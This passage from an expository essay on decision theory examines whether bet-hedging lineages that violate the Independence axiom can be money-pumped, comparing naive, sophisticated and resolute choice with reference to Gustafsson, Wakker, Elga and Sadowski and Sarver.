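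Okasha's claim is more limited. An expected utility maximiser can value a gamble if it knows only that the gamble gives it 9 or 1 offspring with equal probability. The growth criterion also requires information about how correlated the outcomes are across copies of the agent, because the gamble's value can be anywhere from 3 to 5 depending on that correlation. Okasha concludes that what is best for evolution and what is rational for the individual can differ, but he acknowledges that this assumes an individual's utility depends only on its own number of offspring.

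The obvious reply is to drop that assumption and let outcomes describe the whole lineage. If an outcome is the factor by which the lineage multiplies in a year, and its utility is the logarithm of that factor, then V is expected utility. Tossing private coins between A and B no longer counts as a gamble, since it multiplies the lineage by 2.5 whatever the weather. Only shared coins produce gambles over these outcomes, and Independence holds for those gambles. Robson's example is no longer a problem either, because neither a certain 5 nor a shared chance of 1.5 or 9.5 dominates the other.

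This description preserves the entire ranking of policies and every axiom except Continuity, which still fails where extinction is possible. It does so by treating the lineage as the agent. Grafen resists this because individuals that share a genotype don't make decisions together. In his own description, the decision-maker is the individual, which maximises its offspring relative to the lineage's mean. Okasha attributes the corresponding defense of expected utility to Curry (2001).

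Using relative offspring as utility preserves the best policy but not the whole ranking of policies. At the best mixture of A and B, a copy is indifferent among A, B and S, even though a lineage that always chose A would grow much more slowly than one that always chose S. The copy also needs to know how well the others are doing, which Okasha doubts most organisms could track. He thinks animals may instead have evolved to care about their own absolute number of offspring, or about food and sex, in which case we should expect violations of expected utility after all.

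An advantage of counting only a copy's own offspring is that it shows what the individual loses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch builds on this in his review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He compares the gene to an investor who fears trouble in one country and persuades several companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company, but it spreads the investor's risk. In Birch's view, the apparent irrationality of copies that choose a dominated gamble is a conflict of interest between the gene and the organisms that carry it.

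The reply is mathematically correct, though similar redescriptions can remove many apparent violations. Sadowski and Sarver show that expected utility can seem to fail even under purely private risk if an observer misses some of an agent's choices. Suppose an animal must grow a thick or thin coat before it learns whether it will live somewhere cold or warm, and it has 4 offspring if the coat fits and 1 if it doesn't. If either climate is guaranteed, the animal can have 4 offspring, but a coin toss between the two gives it an average of only 2.5. The animal seems to violate Independence by disliking a mix of two equally good options, but the violation disappears once we count the coat as part of the choice.

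Both sides of the dispute agree on which policy grows fastest. Whether a trader can exploit an agent depends on the calculation the agent makes when an offer arrives. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't change which offers the agent accepts, so it can't protect the agent.

### Why an agent that ranks its total position is safe

An agent's total position is everything it holds in each way the world might turn out. For a bet-hedger, this includes what every copy will get in each condition. Suppose the agent ranks total positions by a single increasing function, one that goes up whenever a position improves in some conditions and gets worse in none. Then no series of trades made before any news arrives can lead it to a sure loss.

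The proof is short. Let x₀ be the starting position and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the positions after each trade. The agent accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower the ranking, so

V(x₀) ≤ V(x₁) ≤ … ≤ V(xₙ)

If the trades had produced a sure loss, xₙ would be worse than x₀ in every condition. Since V is increasing, V(xₙ) would then be less than V(x₀), which contradicts the line above. The argument doesn't use Independence.

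The growth criterion, V, increases with the payoff in each condition as long as the lineage has some offspring in every condition. If it has none in some condition, V is already minus infinity, and giving away payoffs in the other conditions can't lower it further. A lineage with no offspring in dry years could therefore give away its wet-year payoffs without changing its ranking.

Suppose a lineage holds the private mixture of S and B, worth 2.385. A trader offers to replace S with A for 4% of every payoff. The lineage accepts because the new position is worth 0.96 × 2.5 = 2.4. The trader then offers to put S back for free, expecting the lineage to agree because S is better than A on its own. The lineage refuses because the swap would lower the position's value to 0.96 × 2.385, or about 2.29. In return for the 4%, the lineage now has a mean payoff of 2.4 in both kinds of year, instead of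 1.75 in wet years and 3.25 in dry ones.

The protection also covers agents that don't hedge their bets, so it isn't evidence that bet-hedgers' preferences are wise. It even covers the agent that believed both "wet" and "dry" to degree 0.51 and lost 2 cents on two tickets. Suppose that agent instead ranked its total position by adding 0.51 times its holdings in a wet year to 0.51 times its holdings in a dry one. Buying the first ticket for 51 cents would leave it 49 cents up in a wet year and 51 cents down in a dry one, which lowers that sum by about 1 cent. It would refuse the ticket, and the other one for the same reason. The Dutch book would fail even though the agent's beliefs would still be incoherent.

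### The three openings

The proof assumes that the agent uses the same ranking at every trade, applies it to everything it holds, and describes its position correctly. A trader can therefore make a sure profit from an agent that acts on its ranking only if one of these assumptions fails.

News that arrives between trades can change how an agent ranks its options. Once a coin has landed or a forecast has come in, some branches of the original plan can no longer happen to the copy that learned the news, and an agent that judges afresh ignores them. If Independence held, this would do no harm, because those branches would add the same amount to every remaining option. But in a lineage with private coins, the value of what this copy does now depends on what other copies do after different tosses, so a fresh evaluation can reverse the original ranking. Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary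 Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, describe the general problem that preferences outside expected utility theory usually can't satisfy both fresh evaluation and dynamic consistency. A money pump can exploit the reversal by offering one trade before the coin lands and another after it.

An agent can also be exposed to Dutch books if it values each bet as though it were the only one, or if each copy decides as though no other copy had received the same offer. The value of a bet depends on what the lineage already holds. For example, a bet that pays in dry years is worth more to a lineage that always chooses A than to one that always chooses B. If the agent ignores this, every trade can look like an improvement while the total position gets worse.

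Finally, a trader can lie about whether the copies' risks are correlated. A copy can't detect the lie from its own results, because its odds are the same whether the risk is shared or private. If the risk is already private, a trader who convinces the lineage otherwise can charge it a fee for protection it already has, leaving its gamble otherwise unchanged.

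## A money pump against an agent that judges afresh

Suppose every copy in a large lineage plans to toss its own coin, then do S on heads or B on tails. Each copy learns the weather only after acting. A trader makes every copy the same two offers, one before the toss and one after it. The copies are naive, so they judge each offer without considering later ones. They also use fresh evaluation, so after heads they ignore what they would have done on tails.

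### Two trades around one toss

In the first trade, the trader replaces S with A for a fee of 0.1 offspring per copy. The swap raises the lineage's growth factor from 2.385 to 2.5, or 2.4 after the fee. The copies accept, as they would for any fee below about 0.115.

Then each copy tosses its coin. A copy that gets tails does B, and the trader makes it no further offer. A copy that gets heads now holds A. Judging afresh, it compares A alone (growth factor 2) with S alone (growth factor 2.5), so it would pay up to about 0.5 to exchange A for S, and the trader charges it 0.4.

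| Coin | Weather | Payoff under the original plan | Payoff after the trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Wet | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Heads | Dry | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | Wet | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tails | Dry | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Each copy does what it would have done without the trader, but it has fewer offspring in all four cases. Unlike the merchant's insurance premium, this is a sure loss, because the copy gets nothing in return in any case. The trader hands back the S it took and recovers the A it gave, so it ends up with no bet on the weather. It collects 0.3 offspring per copy on average, and the lineage's growth factor falls from 2.385 to about 2.07.

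A copy can fall for this even if it considers all the offers at the start. Its best plan is to buy A and keep it, which is worth 2.4, so it buys A. It then gets heads and abandons the plan. The two trades therefore exploit both the agent Gustafsson calls myopic and the one he calls naive.

The reversal happens because a copy applies the growth criterion, which averages over private luck inside the logarithm, to its own gamble. Before the toss, the copy's even odds of doing A or B match the shares of the lineage that will do each, so the formula gives the right answer. After the toss, a copy that got A has no private luck left to average over, so the formula gives the growth factor of a lineage in which everyone does A, although half of this lineage is doing B.

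### Paying to toss again

The same mistake lets a trader sell the agent the same coin toss repeatedly. Suppose each copy starts with a free toss between A and B, which it values at 2.5. Once the coin lands, the copy holds A or B and values either one at 2. It values another toss at 2.5, so it will pay up to 0.5 to toss again. After the second toss, the copy again holds A or B, but it has paid the fee.

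If the trader charges c offspring for each of n re-tosses, the lineage loses nc offspring per copy for a coin toss it already had. Nine re-tosses at 0.1 each reduce its mean payoff from 2.5 to 1.6 in both wet and dry years. The copies don't become more reluctant to re-toss as they lose offspring. After eight fees, A yields only 3.2 in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, so a copy values A at 0.8, but it values another toss at 1.7 before the fee. The trader has to stop after ten fees, because a copy with the wrong act for the weather then has no offspring left.

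A single copy doesn't lose in every case. For example, a copy might get A on its first toss, give up 0.1 offspring for another toss at the same odds, and get B before a dry year. It then has 3.9 offspring instead of 1. The lineage can't gain this way, because half its members do A and half do B after every round, so it is sure to lose nc per copy whatever the weather. In the two-trade pump, each copy also loses in every case, because the same toss decides its act with or without the trader.

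Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) describe this problem in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* for any agent that is indifferent between two lotteries but would rather toss a coin to choose between them. They point out that the problem looks even worse if the agent prefers one lottery, because it would then never want to carry out the other after the toss.

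How much dynamic consistency restricts preferences depends on the other assumptions, and Dekel and colleagues list results ranging from no restriction to full expected utility. Green (1987) gives an intermediate result in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*. Under his assumptions, a dynamically consistent agent's preferences must be quasi-convex, meaning that it never values a mixture of two options above both of them. A bet-hedger violates this condition whenever it prefers a private coin toss between A and B to either act.

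### Gustafsson's argument for Independence

The two-trade pump depends on the agent's failure to anticipate its own response to the second offer. Gustafsson's own pump for Independence works even on an agent that knows the whole series of offers and looks ahead. With the acts of the running example, it goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with "heads: A, tails: B", which it values at 2.5.
2. Before the toss, the trader offers to leave it alone with this plan in exchange for a small fee.
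3. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to exchange A for S at no charge.
4. The agent prefers S to A, so it predicts that it would accept. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to "heads: S, tails: B", which it values at 2.385.
5. Paying the fee leaves the agent with 2.5 minus the fee, so it pays anything below about 0.115.

The agent could have kept its plan for free by refusing both offers. Instead it pays a fee and ends up with the same plan. Since the same coin decides its act either way, it is worse off however the coin lands and whatever the weather. The pump ends as soon as the agent pays, so Gustafsson doesn't have to assume that an agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice.

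The argument rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | Whether the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of preference | An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small fee | Yes, for fees below about 0.115 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account | Only if the agent is sophisticated |
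| Decision-tree separability | Only what the agent can still reach matters to its choice | Yes, because the agent uses fresh evaluation |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could make both offers | Only if the trader can still trade after the toss |
| Unexploitability | A rational agent that knows the offers never pays a trader for what it could have kept for free | No, because the agent pays |
| Preferential invulnerability | If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are always irrational | This is a claim about rationality, which the example can't test |

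A copy can't give up 0.1 of an offspring as a fee, but it could accept a private 10% chance of giving up one. Gustafsson suggests replacing small fees with small chances of larger ones in this way when a good can't be divided. Under the growth criterion, this is equivalent to a certain loss of 0.1, because private luck averages out across the lineage.

Gustafsson also shows how to exploit an agent that is indifferent between two options but prefers a mixture of them, as a bet-hedger does with A and B. The trader makes one option slightly worse. If A yields 0.1 less in both kinds of year, its growth factor is about 1.87, so the agent strictly prefers B. But a private toss between the reduced A and B is worth 2.45, so the agent prefers the toss to B alone, and the trader can use the same pump as before.

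The first four assumptions determine whether the agent pays. The last two concern whether paying makes its preferences irrational and don't affect how much it would lose. *There are no coherence theorems* similarly argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. It also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

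*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) disputes the step from loss to irrationality. It argues that if an agent values certain kinds of uncertain prospect for their own sake, its behaviour in a series of choices can't establish that it is irrational. This defence doesn't suit a bet-hedger very well, because the coin benefits the lineage only by helping it grow, and the pump slows that growth.

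### A pump for the urn bets

A trader can also exploit the Ellsberg preferences. In the urn example, each copy has an urn with one black ball and two others, each red or yellow, and the mix is the same in every urn. The copies would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".

*Money-Pump Arguments* has a second pump for preferences like these, and a simpler version of it works on a naive agent. Each copy starts with a private coin toss that gives it a bet on "black or yellow" if it lands heads and a bet on red if it lands tails. Half the lineage wins, whatever the urns contain. After the toss, the trader makes two offers:

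- A copy with "black or yellow" can switch to "red or yellow". Judging afresh, it sees its growth factor rise from 0.61 to 0.67, so it will give up about 9% of its winnings to switch.
- A copy with red can switch to black. If the urns contain no red balls, a lineage that bets on red dies out. The copy will therefore give up any share of its winnings short of all of them.

After the switches, half the copies bet on "red or yellow" and half on black. Exactly half still win, whatever the urns contain, so the lineage gains nothing from switching. If the trader takes 9% of the first group's winnings and half of the second's, the lineage keeps about 0.39 offspring per copy instead of 0.5.

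In Gustafsson's version, the agent foresees the switches and pays a fee at the start to avoid them. The argument needs the extra premise that if two gambles offer the same outcomes at the same odds, except that one also charges a fee whatever the outcome, the agent prefers the one without the fee. He thinks even people who dislike risk can accept this premise. But the growth criterion can violate it, because the criterion also depends on whether the copies' outcomes are correlated.

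If all the copies follow one shared coin, tails makes the whole lineage bet on red, and the lineage dies out if there are no red balls. The switches remove this danger, so the lineage has good reason to pay for them, even though they leave each copy's overall chance of winning unchanged. The trader can therefore exploit the lineage in this way only if the coins are private.

### Tossing a coin over the offer

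So far, the agent has answered every offer with yes or no. Each copy of a bet-hedger could instead toss its own coin to decide whether to accept. The lineage would then hold a mixture of the old position and the new one, which may be worth more than either alone.

In the two-trade pump, the best response to the first offer at a fee of 0.1 is to accept with a probability of about 57%. A copy that accepts, gets heads and then judges afresh would accept the second offer at 0.4 with a probability of about 62%. Some copies therefore buy A and don't sell it back. They each have 3.9 offspring in a wet year, compared with 2.5 under their original plan, so they don't suffer a sure loss. The trader is also left with a position that depends on the weather.

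Randomising protects much less against small fees. If the trader charges 0.01 per trade, the best probabilities of accepting are about 96% and 99%. The trader makes less from each copy, but very few refuse.

Even against large fees, the defence works only if each copy acts on the result of its coin toss. Suppose a copy's toss comes up "refuse" for the second offer, but the trader leaves the offer open. An agent that judges afresh will want to toss again, just as it wanted another toss between A and B. If it accepts with a probability of 62% each time, fewer than one copy in a hundred will still be refusing after five tosses. Gustafsson raises a similar worry about an agent that randomises to try to escape an endless series of offers, since it may be tempted to randomise again.

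### Trading after the toss

The trader also has to make the second offer after the coin lands but before the copies learn the weather. If it makes both offers before the toss, the copies still rank their total position and refuse to put S back, even for free. If it waits until the copies know the weather, those with A in a wet year will keep it, because A gives them more than S.

In nature, this gap may not give a trader any opportunity. A seed that has started growing into its dry-year form can't switch to another. A copy that tosses a coin and acts on it immediately is also safe. The trader needs an agent that knows the result of its toss, hasn't yet acted, and can still exchange one act for another. The trader doesn't need to see the coin, because it can offer S in exchange for A, and only copies that got heads will have A to give.

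### Ignoring the other copies

A copy accepts the second trade only if it forgets what the rest of the lineage is doing. Suppose every copy has bought A and this one got heads. If all the copies with A exchanged it for S, the lineage's growth factor would fall from 2.4 to about 2.28 before any further fee. If this copy alone switched, the lineage's growth would barely change, so the copy can use Grafen's weights, which value offspring more in years when the rest of the lineage has few. The lineage's mean payoff is 2.4 in both kinds of year, so A and S are equally valuable to the copy, and it has no reason to pay to switch.

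The same holds if the trader approaches only one copy while the rest keep "heads: S, tails: B". The lineage then has a mean payoff of 1.75 in wet years and 3.25 in dry ones. With Grafen's weights and before any fees, A is worth about 1.30 to this copy and S about 1.10. The copy is right to buy A, and it doesn't sell A back after heads because it still prefers A.

These copies still use fresh evaluation. They ignore what they themselves would have done on tails, but they count what others are doing now. For them, the argument for Independence fails at its fourth step, because S is better than A only when the whole lineage does one or the other. After heads, they choose between A and S while half the lineage does B.

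Machina (1989) gives an example with the same structure in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, in which a mother has one treat and two children. As *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it, she doesn't mind which child gets the treat but prefers to decide by tossing a coin. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother gives her the treat and doesn't want to toss again. Machina concludes that it can be rational to care about the branch that didn't happen.

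Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without a toss. The textbook chapter *Risk* likewise recommends checking whether the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. But Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, anyone could explain away any inconsistency by describing the outcomes in more detail.

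The bet-hedger's case seems to meet this condition more easily than the mother's. Doing A while half the lineage does B differs from doing A while everyone does A, because the lineage grows faster in the first case. The copy also needs no new information to tell the two cases apart, since it was already counting on half the lineage to do B when it paid for A.

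## What foresight saves and what it still costs

A naive copy loses to both pumps because it doesn't consider what it will do after the next coin toss. A sophisticated copy also uses fresh evaluation, so it would make the same trades after the toss, but it knows this beforehand and can plan around it.

### Reasoning from the last choice to the first

The usual method is backward induction. The agent works out what it would do at the last choice it could face, treats that as settled, and then does the same for the choice before, continuing until it reaches the present. Someone who declines to sit down at a card table because he knows he would stay all night is reasoning this way.

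In the two-trade pump, the last choice comes after heads. A copy that has bought A for 0.1 can keep it, which it would then value at about 1.87, or pay another 0.4 for S and have 2.0, so it would pay. Before the toss, the copy predicts this and expects a growth factor of 2.07 if it buys A. Refusing leaves it with "heads: S, tails: B", worth 2.385, so it refuses and the trader earns nothing.

The copy still misses a gain. If it could trust itself to keep A, the first trade would be worth 2.4 after the fee. If the trader gave it A for free, keeping A would be worth 2.5. But the copy would refuse even this gift as long as it expected the offer to swap A for S at 0.4, because accepting the gift would then leave it with about 2.17.

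In the re-toss pump, the trader offers n further tosses between A and B for c offspring each. At the last offer, a sophisticated copy accepts if c is below 0.5, as a naive one would. At the second-to-last offer, it knows it will buy the last toss anyway, so buying this one would only add a second fee. The same holds for every earlier offer, so the sophisticated copy gives up c offspring in total, while the naive copy gives up nc. With nine offers at 0.1, the growth factor is 2.4 for the sophisticated copy and 1.6 for the naive one.

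If S is available at the start, the sophisticated copy can avoid even the single fee by choosing S instead of tossing. It would prefer a safe act that yields 2.41 to a free coin toss that it expects to pay 0.1 to repeat. Foresight can thus shift a lineage from randomising towards playing safe, which reduces its growth.

Some of these predictions are better justified than others. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) object that backward induction normally assumes an agent would act rationally, and trust itself to keep doing so, even at choices it could reach only by acting irrationally. They avoid this problem by using series of choices in which taking the option backward induction recommends always ends the series.

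The two-trade pump has this form, because the trader makes no further offer to a copy that refuses A. Suppose buying A were rational. The copy would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, choose rationally there, and swap A for S. It would end up worse off than if it had refused A, so buying A can't be rational.

The re-toss pump doesn't have this form, because a copy that refuses one offer still faces the next. Suppose there are two offers at 0.1, and the copy believes that if it mistakenly refused the first, it would also mistakenly refuse the second. It would then compare 2.3 for buying both with 2 for buying neither, so it would buy both. To conclude that it pays only once, we need the stronger assumption that it would recover from its mistakes.

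With that assumption, foresight limits how much a lineage can lose before the weather is known. After the first toss, a copy that holds A or B won't enter any series of trades that it expects to leave it with less than 2. Averaging the results of the two groups never gives a growth factor below the geometric mean of theirs, so the lineage's growth factor also stays at 2 or above, which is what the same plan would be worth with a shared coin. For "heads: S, tails: B", the minimum is 2.236. The naive lineage can fall well below 2.

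### Paying to have fewer choices

A sophisticated copy would pay for a device that made it carry out its plan. If the trader gives A away, a device that makes the copy keep A after heads is worth up to about 0.115, the difference between 2.5 and 2.385. If the copy must also pay 0.1 for A, the device is worth only about 0.015.

The trader can also create the need for the device and then sell it. In Gustafsson's pump for Independence, the agent already has "heads: A, tails: B" and pays the trader not to offer S after heads. Foresight causes the payment in this pump but reduces it in the other two.

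| Offers | Growth factor if the agent refuses them all | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A for 0.1, then swap A for S for 0.4 after heads | 2.385 | Makes both trades: 2.07 | Pays nothing: 2.385 |
| Nine re-tosses at 0.1 each | 2.5 | Pays 0.9: 1.6 | Pays 0.1: 2.4 |
| Pay 0.1 now to prevent a free swap of A for S after heads | 2.5 | Pays nothing: 2.385 | Pays 0.1: 2.4 |

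In the last row, the naive agent never pays the trader. It swaps A for S after heads, which leaves it worse off in a wet year but better off in a dry one. Only the sophisticated agent suffers a sure loss, but its lineage grows faster than the naive agent's. So although a sure loss is evidence that something has gone wrong, it isn't a good measure of how much.

### Paying not to see the coin

The same agent may pay to avoid information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates Independence will sometimes turn down free information for reasons they regard as fully rational.

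Suppose a copy will do B if its coin lands tails and must choose between A and S if it lands heads. If it chooses before seeing the coin, it picks A, and the plan "heads: A, tails: B" is worth 2.5. If it looks first and sees heads, it evaluates the choice afresh and picks S. Looking first therefore gives it the plan "heads: S, tails: B", which is worth 2.385, so the copy would pay up to about 0.115 not to look.

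An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because it can use free information when that helps and otherwise do what it would have done without the information. The sophisticated bet-hedger could also ignore the coin, but it predicts that it won't.

Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive, and that the information changes only what it knows, so it mustn't enjoy having a simpler decision to make or dread what it might find out. Wakker doesn't assume dynamic consistency, because it is more or less equivalent to Independence in this setting and assuming it would have made the argument circular. The agent only has to foresee what it will choose after looking, and needn't approve of that choice beforehand.

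The argument also requires the same random event to decide both mixtures. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, shows that someone who violates Independence might welcome the information if each mixture had its own die, because seeing both rolls could help them choose the luckier ticket. Here the same coin toss decides the outcome under either plan, so Wakker's condition holds.

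In the same set of commentaries, David Kelsey imagines someone who might carry a gene that causes death at about 40. She may not want to take the test, even if the result would change none of her options, because she doesn't want to live with the knowledge. Wakker replies that such knowledge seems to change how good her life is, which his argument rules out. Whichever of them is right, the example does little to defend a bet-hedger against the charge that refusing free information is irrational. The copy avoids looking at its coin only because it would act on what it saw in a way that slows its lineage's growth, not because knowing the result would bother it.

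Seeing the coin without the weather harms the bet-hedger, but it does not dislike all information. Schlee, in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom, and he thinks this softens Wakker's objection. If the copy learns both the coin and the weather before choosing, it picks A after heads in a wet year and S after heads in a dry one. The lineage then averages 2.5 offspring in wet years and 3.25 in dry ones, for a growth factor of 2.85.

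### Paying not to learn whether a bet matches the weather

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend this kind of argument to a wide class of agents. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers to bet on events whose odds it knows well. Elga and Gustafsson define this through preferences alone. An agent is ambiguity-averse if, for some pair of prizes, it would rather bet on one event than on another, and would also rather bet against the first than against the second.

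Bet-hedgers fit this definition even when they know the odds of every event. Suppose a winning bet yields 4 offspring and a losing one yields 1. A bet on the copy's own coin, on heads or tails, is worth 2.5 to the lineage. A bet on a wet year is act A and a bet on a dry year is act B, each worth 2. So the copy would rather bet on heads than on a wet year, and on tails than on a dry year.

Now suppose the copy is going to learn whether its coin matches the weather, where heads matches wet and tails matches dry. If they match, bets on heads and wet win together, so the copy is indifferent between them. If they don't match, there are two possibilities:

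- The copy likes the bet on wet at least as much as the bet on heads. Its original preference for heads over wet then disappears whatever it learns.
- The copy likes the bet on heads at least as much as the bet on wet. Without a match, "dry" wins exactly when "heads" does, and "tails" wins exactly when "wet" does. So it likes dry at least as much as tails, and its original preference for tails over dry disappears whatever it learns.

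Either way, the copy knows in advance that it will lose one of its preferences, so a trader can charge it to withhold the news. Suppose the copy has a bet on heads that pays 0.1 less than usual, worth 2.4 to the lineage. The trader will reveal whether the coin matches the weather, then offer to swap the bet for A at no charge, unless the copy pays a fee now. Once the copy knows the answer, its bet depends only on the weather, paying 3.9 in one kind of year and 0.9 in the other. It would then reassess the bet as worth 1.87, less than the 2 it assigns to A, and switch. The copy foresees this and will pay up to 0.4 to avoid it, although it could have kept the bet for free by refusing both offers.

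Elga and Gustafsson don't assume that the agent's uncertainty takes the form of ordinary probabilities, or that it satisfies the sure-thing principle. Their main assumptions are:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so after it learns something. Its preferences over outcomes don't change, and it knows all this and what choices it will face.
- Once it learns that something is true, it compares acts only by their outcomes in the cases that remain possible. They call this Learning Elimination.
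- It dislikes any added penalty, but when it prefers one option to another, there is some penalty small enough to leave that preference intact.
- It chooses rationally at every point it can reach without an irrational choice, and it takes those choices into account when planning.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein claimed in 2009 that ambiguity-averse agents avoid choosing dominated acts if they look ahead. In reply, Elga and Gustafsson show that looking ahead is what makes such an agent pay the fee. They add that vulnerability alone doesn't settle whether the agent is irrational. One would also have to show that suitable preferences avoid such pumps and answer the objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

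The result doesn't apply if the outcomes describe the whole lineage, because a private bet on heads then no longer offers the same prizes as A. Learning whether one copy's coin matches the weather also gives no reason to move the whole lineage to A.

### Whether the sophisticated agent is exploited

An online debate in 2026 centered on what counts as a money pump. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents can violate Independence without being exploitable. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's result that an agent must satisfy Independence if it is dynamically consistent and uses fresh evaluation. The essay contends that only dynamic consistency is needed to avoid money pumps. It originally concluded that sophisticated agents are safe because they never adopt a plan they will later abandon.

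In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated agents sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, and that this is enough to count as a money pump under the usual definition. The essay's author agreed and added a correction, but maintained that such agents are not exploited by a series of trades that they accept one by one.

Part of the dispute arises because "dynamic consistency" can mean carrying out the plan one adopts or carrying out the plan one judged best. A sophisticated agent is consistent in the first sense, but it may not be in the second, because it first rules out the plans it expects to abandon, and these may include the best one. A copy that thinks "heads: A, tails: B" is best and pays for protection against its own later choices isn't consistent in the second sense.

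On the usual definition, the sophisticated copy is money-pumped when it pays to prevent the swap or to avoid information, and its lineage is money-pumped when its members pay for the last re-toss. The copy isn't money-pumped when it refuses to buy A in the two-trade pump, because it keeps what it had and only misses an improvement. That improvement wouldn't have made it better off in every case, because A yields 1 in a dry year and S yields 2.5.

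One defence is that the copy does nothing wrong by paying. It can't make its later self keep A, so keeping A for free was never an option. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that the payment may be rational given the agent's preferences. But the argument is against the preferences themselves, because they prevent the agent from securing the better plan.

Another defense of the agent counts only losses that a trader can repeat. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* tried to construct a repeatable pump using a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 once they reach the city, but she knows that she won't want to pay by then. A trader charges her $999,999 for a promise of $100.01 if she pays the driver. He then offers her two cents for not paying, which removes her reason to pay the driver, and charges her again to restore it.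 Another commenter replied that this works only if she keeps failing to expect the next offer, and that any agent loses money if it is allowed to keep being wrong. The first commenter agreed that she would pay the trader only a very limited number of times.

That reply shows only that a trader can't keep charging a sophisticated agent within one series of offers that it understands. The agent could still pay again in a later series. A bet-hedging lineage tosses new coins every year, so a trader could openly return each year with the same threat to offer S after heads. Even if the lineage predicted every offer correctly, a fee of 0.1 would make it multiply by 2.4 a year instead of 2.5. It would be about a third smaller after ten years than if it had kept its plan for free, and about 98% smaller after a hundred.

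Philosophers also disagree about whether losses over time can count against an agent's preferences at all. According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), Isaac Levi accepted pragmatic arguments about choices made at a single time but rejected those about sequences of choices. The paper takes a middle position, treating such arguments as conditional advice to an agent that wants to be able to be "disunified as a decision maker" without losing by it. The condition fits a lineage unusually well because its choices are divided among thousands of copies, each judging afresh after its own toss. On Levi's view, losing the fees would not show that the copies' preferences are irrational, but the lineage would still lose the money.

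## Keeping to the plan, and why selection favours it

A sophisticated copy pays the trader because it expects to abandon its plan. A copy that could trust itself to keep A after heads would have no reason to pay. It could buy A at a good price, turn down the later swap, and look at its coin without worrying that it would then abandon the plan.

### Resolute choice

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means keeping to the plan that looked best at the start.

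Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates the idea with an example from Hammond. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms her. Never starting is her second choice, and becoming an addict is her last. But once she has started, she will prefer to carry on. If she is naive, she starts and becomes an addict; if sophisticated, she never starts; and if resolute, she starts and stops in time. The example also shows why people distrust resoluteness, since many addicts presumably meant to stop.

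The drug changes what she wants, but an agent that violates Independence can reverse its choice without any change in its tastes, simply because the coin has landed. The dissertation *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies two premises of the money-pump arguments that McClennen questions. Under Plan Reduction, an agent ranks plans only by their possible outcomes and the odds of each. Under Separability, it treats the rest of a decision as if it were facing it for the first time (fresh evaluation). A resolute agent gives up Separability. McClennen's *Connections* (2012), a chapter of the book that the publisher later put online, presents resolute choice as a solution to the specific problem of an agent whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory.

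Machina reached a similar solution with a different argument. He argued that a risk the agent has borne has been consumed, but still matters to what the agent should do next. After heads, his agent therefore evaluates A and S together with the tails branch that didn't happen, and it prefers A. McClennen's agent may also keep A, but it has to act against its own preference to do so, because it would now rather have S.

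### The growth criterion after the news

A bet-hedger generally can't have both dynamic consistency and fresh evaluation, so Sadowski and Sarver worked out which one selection would favour. In their model, each copy receives a private signal, chooses an act, and then finds out how many offspring it has. A plan assigns an act to every signal.

Suppose all the copies follow the plan except those that receive one particular signal, which switch to a new act. In a simplified notation, the lineage's long-run growth rate is then

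V(new act | signal, plan) = Σ p(s) ln [k(s) x(s) + r(s)]

The terms are:

- p(s) is the probability of shared condition s, such as a wet year. It keeps the value it had before the signal arrived.
- k(s) is the share of copies that receive this signal when the condition is s.
- x(s) is the average payoff of the new act to those copies. If the signal says something about a copy's private luck, that information goes in here.
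- r(s) is what the other copies add to the lineage's mean payoff by following the plan after their own signals.

The expression in brackets is the lineage's mean payoff in condition s, so the formula is the growth criterion applied to the whole plan with one part replaced. An agent that uses the growth criterion before the signal and this formula afterwards maximises the same quantity both times, so it carries out the plan it judged best. This is Sadowski and Sarver's theorem that the growth-maximising policy is dynamically consistent. The policy violates fresh evaluation because r(s) depends on what the copies with other signals do under the plan.

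In the running example, the signal is the result of the private coin, and the plan is to do A on heads and B on tails. Half the copies get heads in either kind of year, so k(s) is ½. The copies that get tails do B, so r(s) is 0.5 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one.

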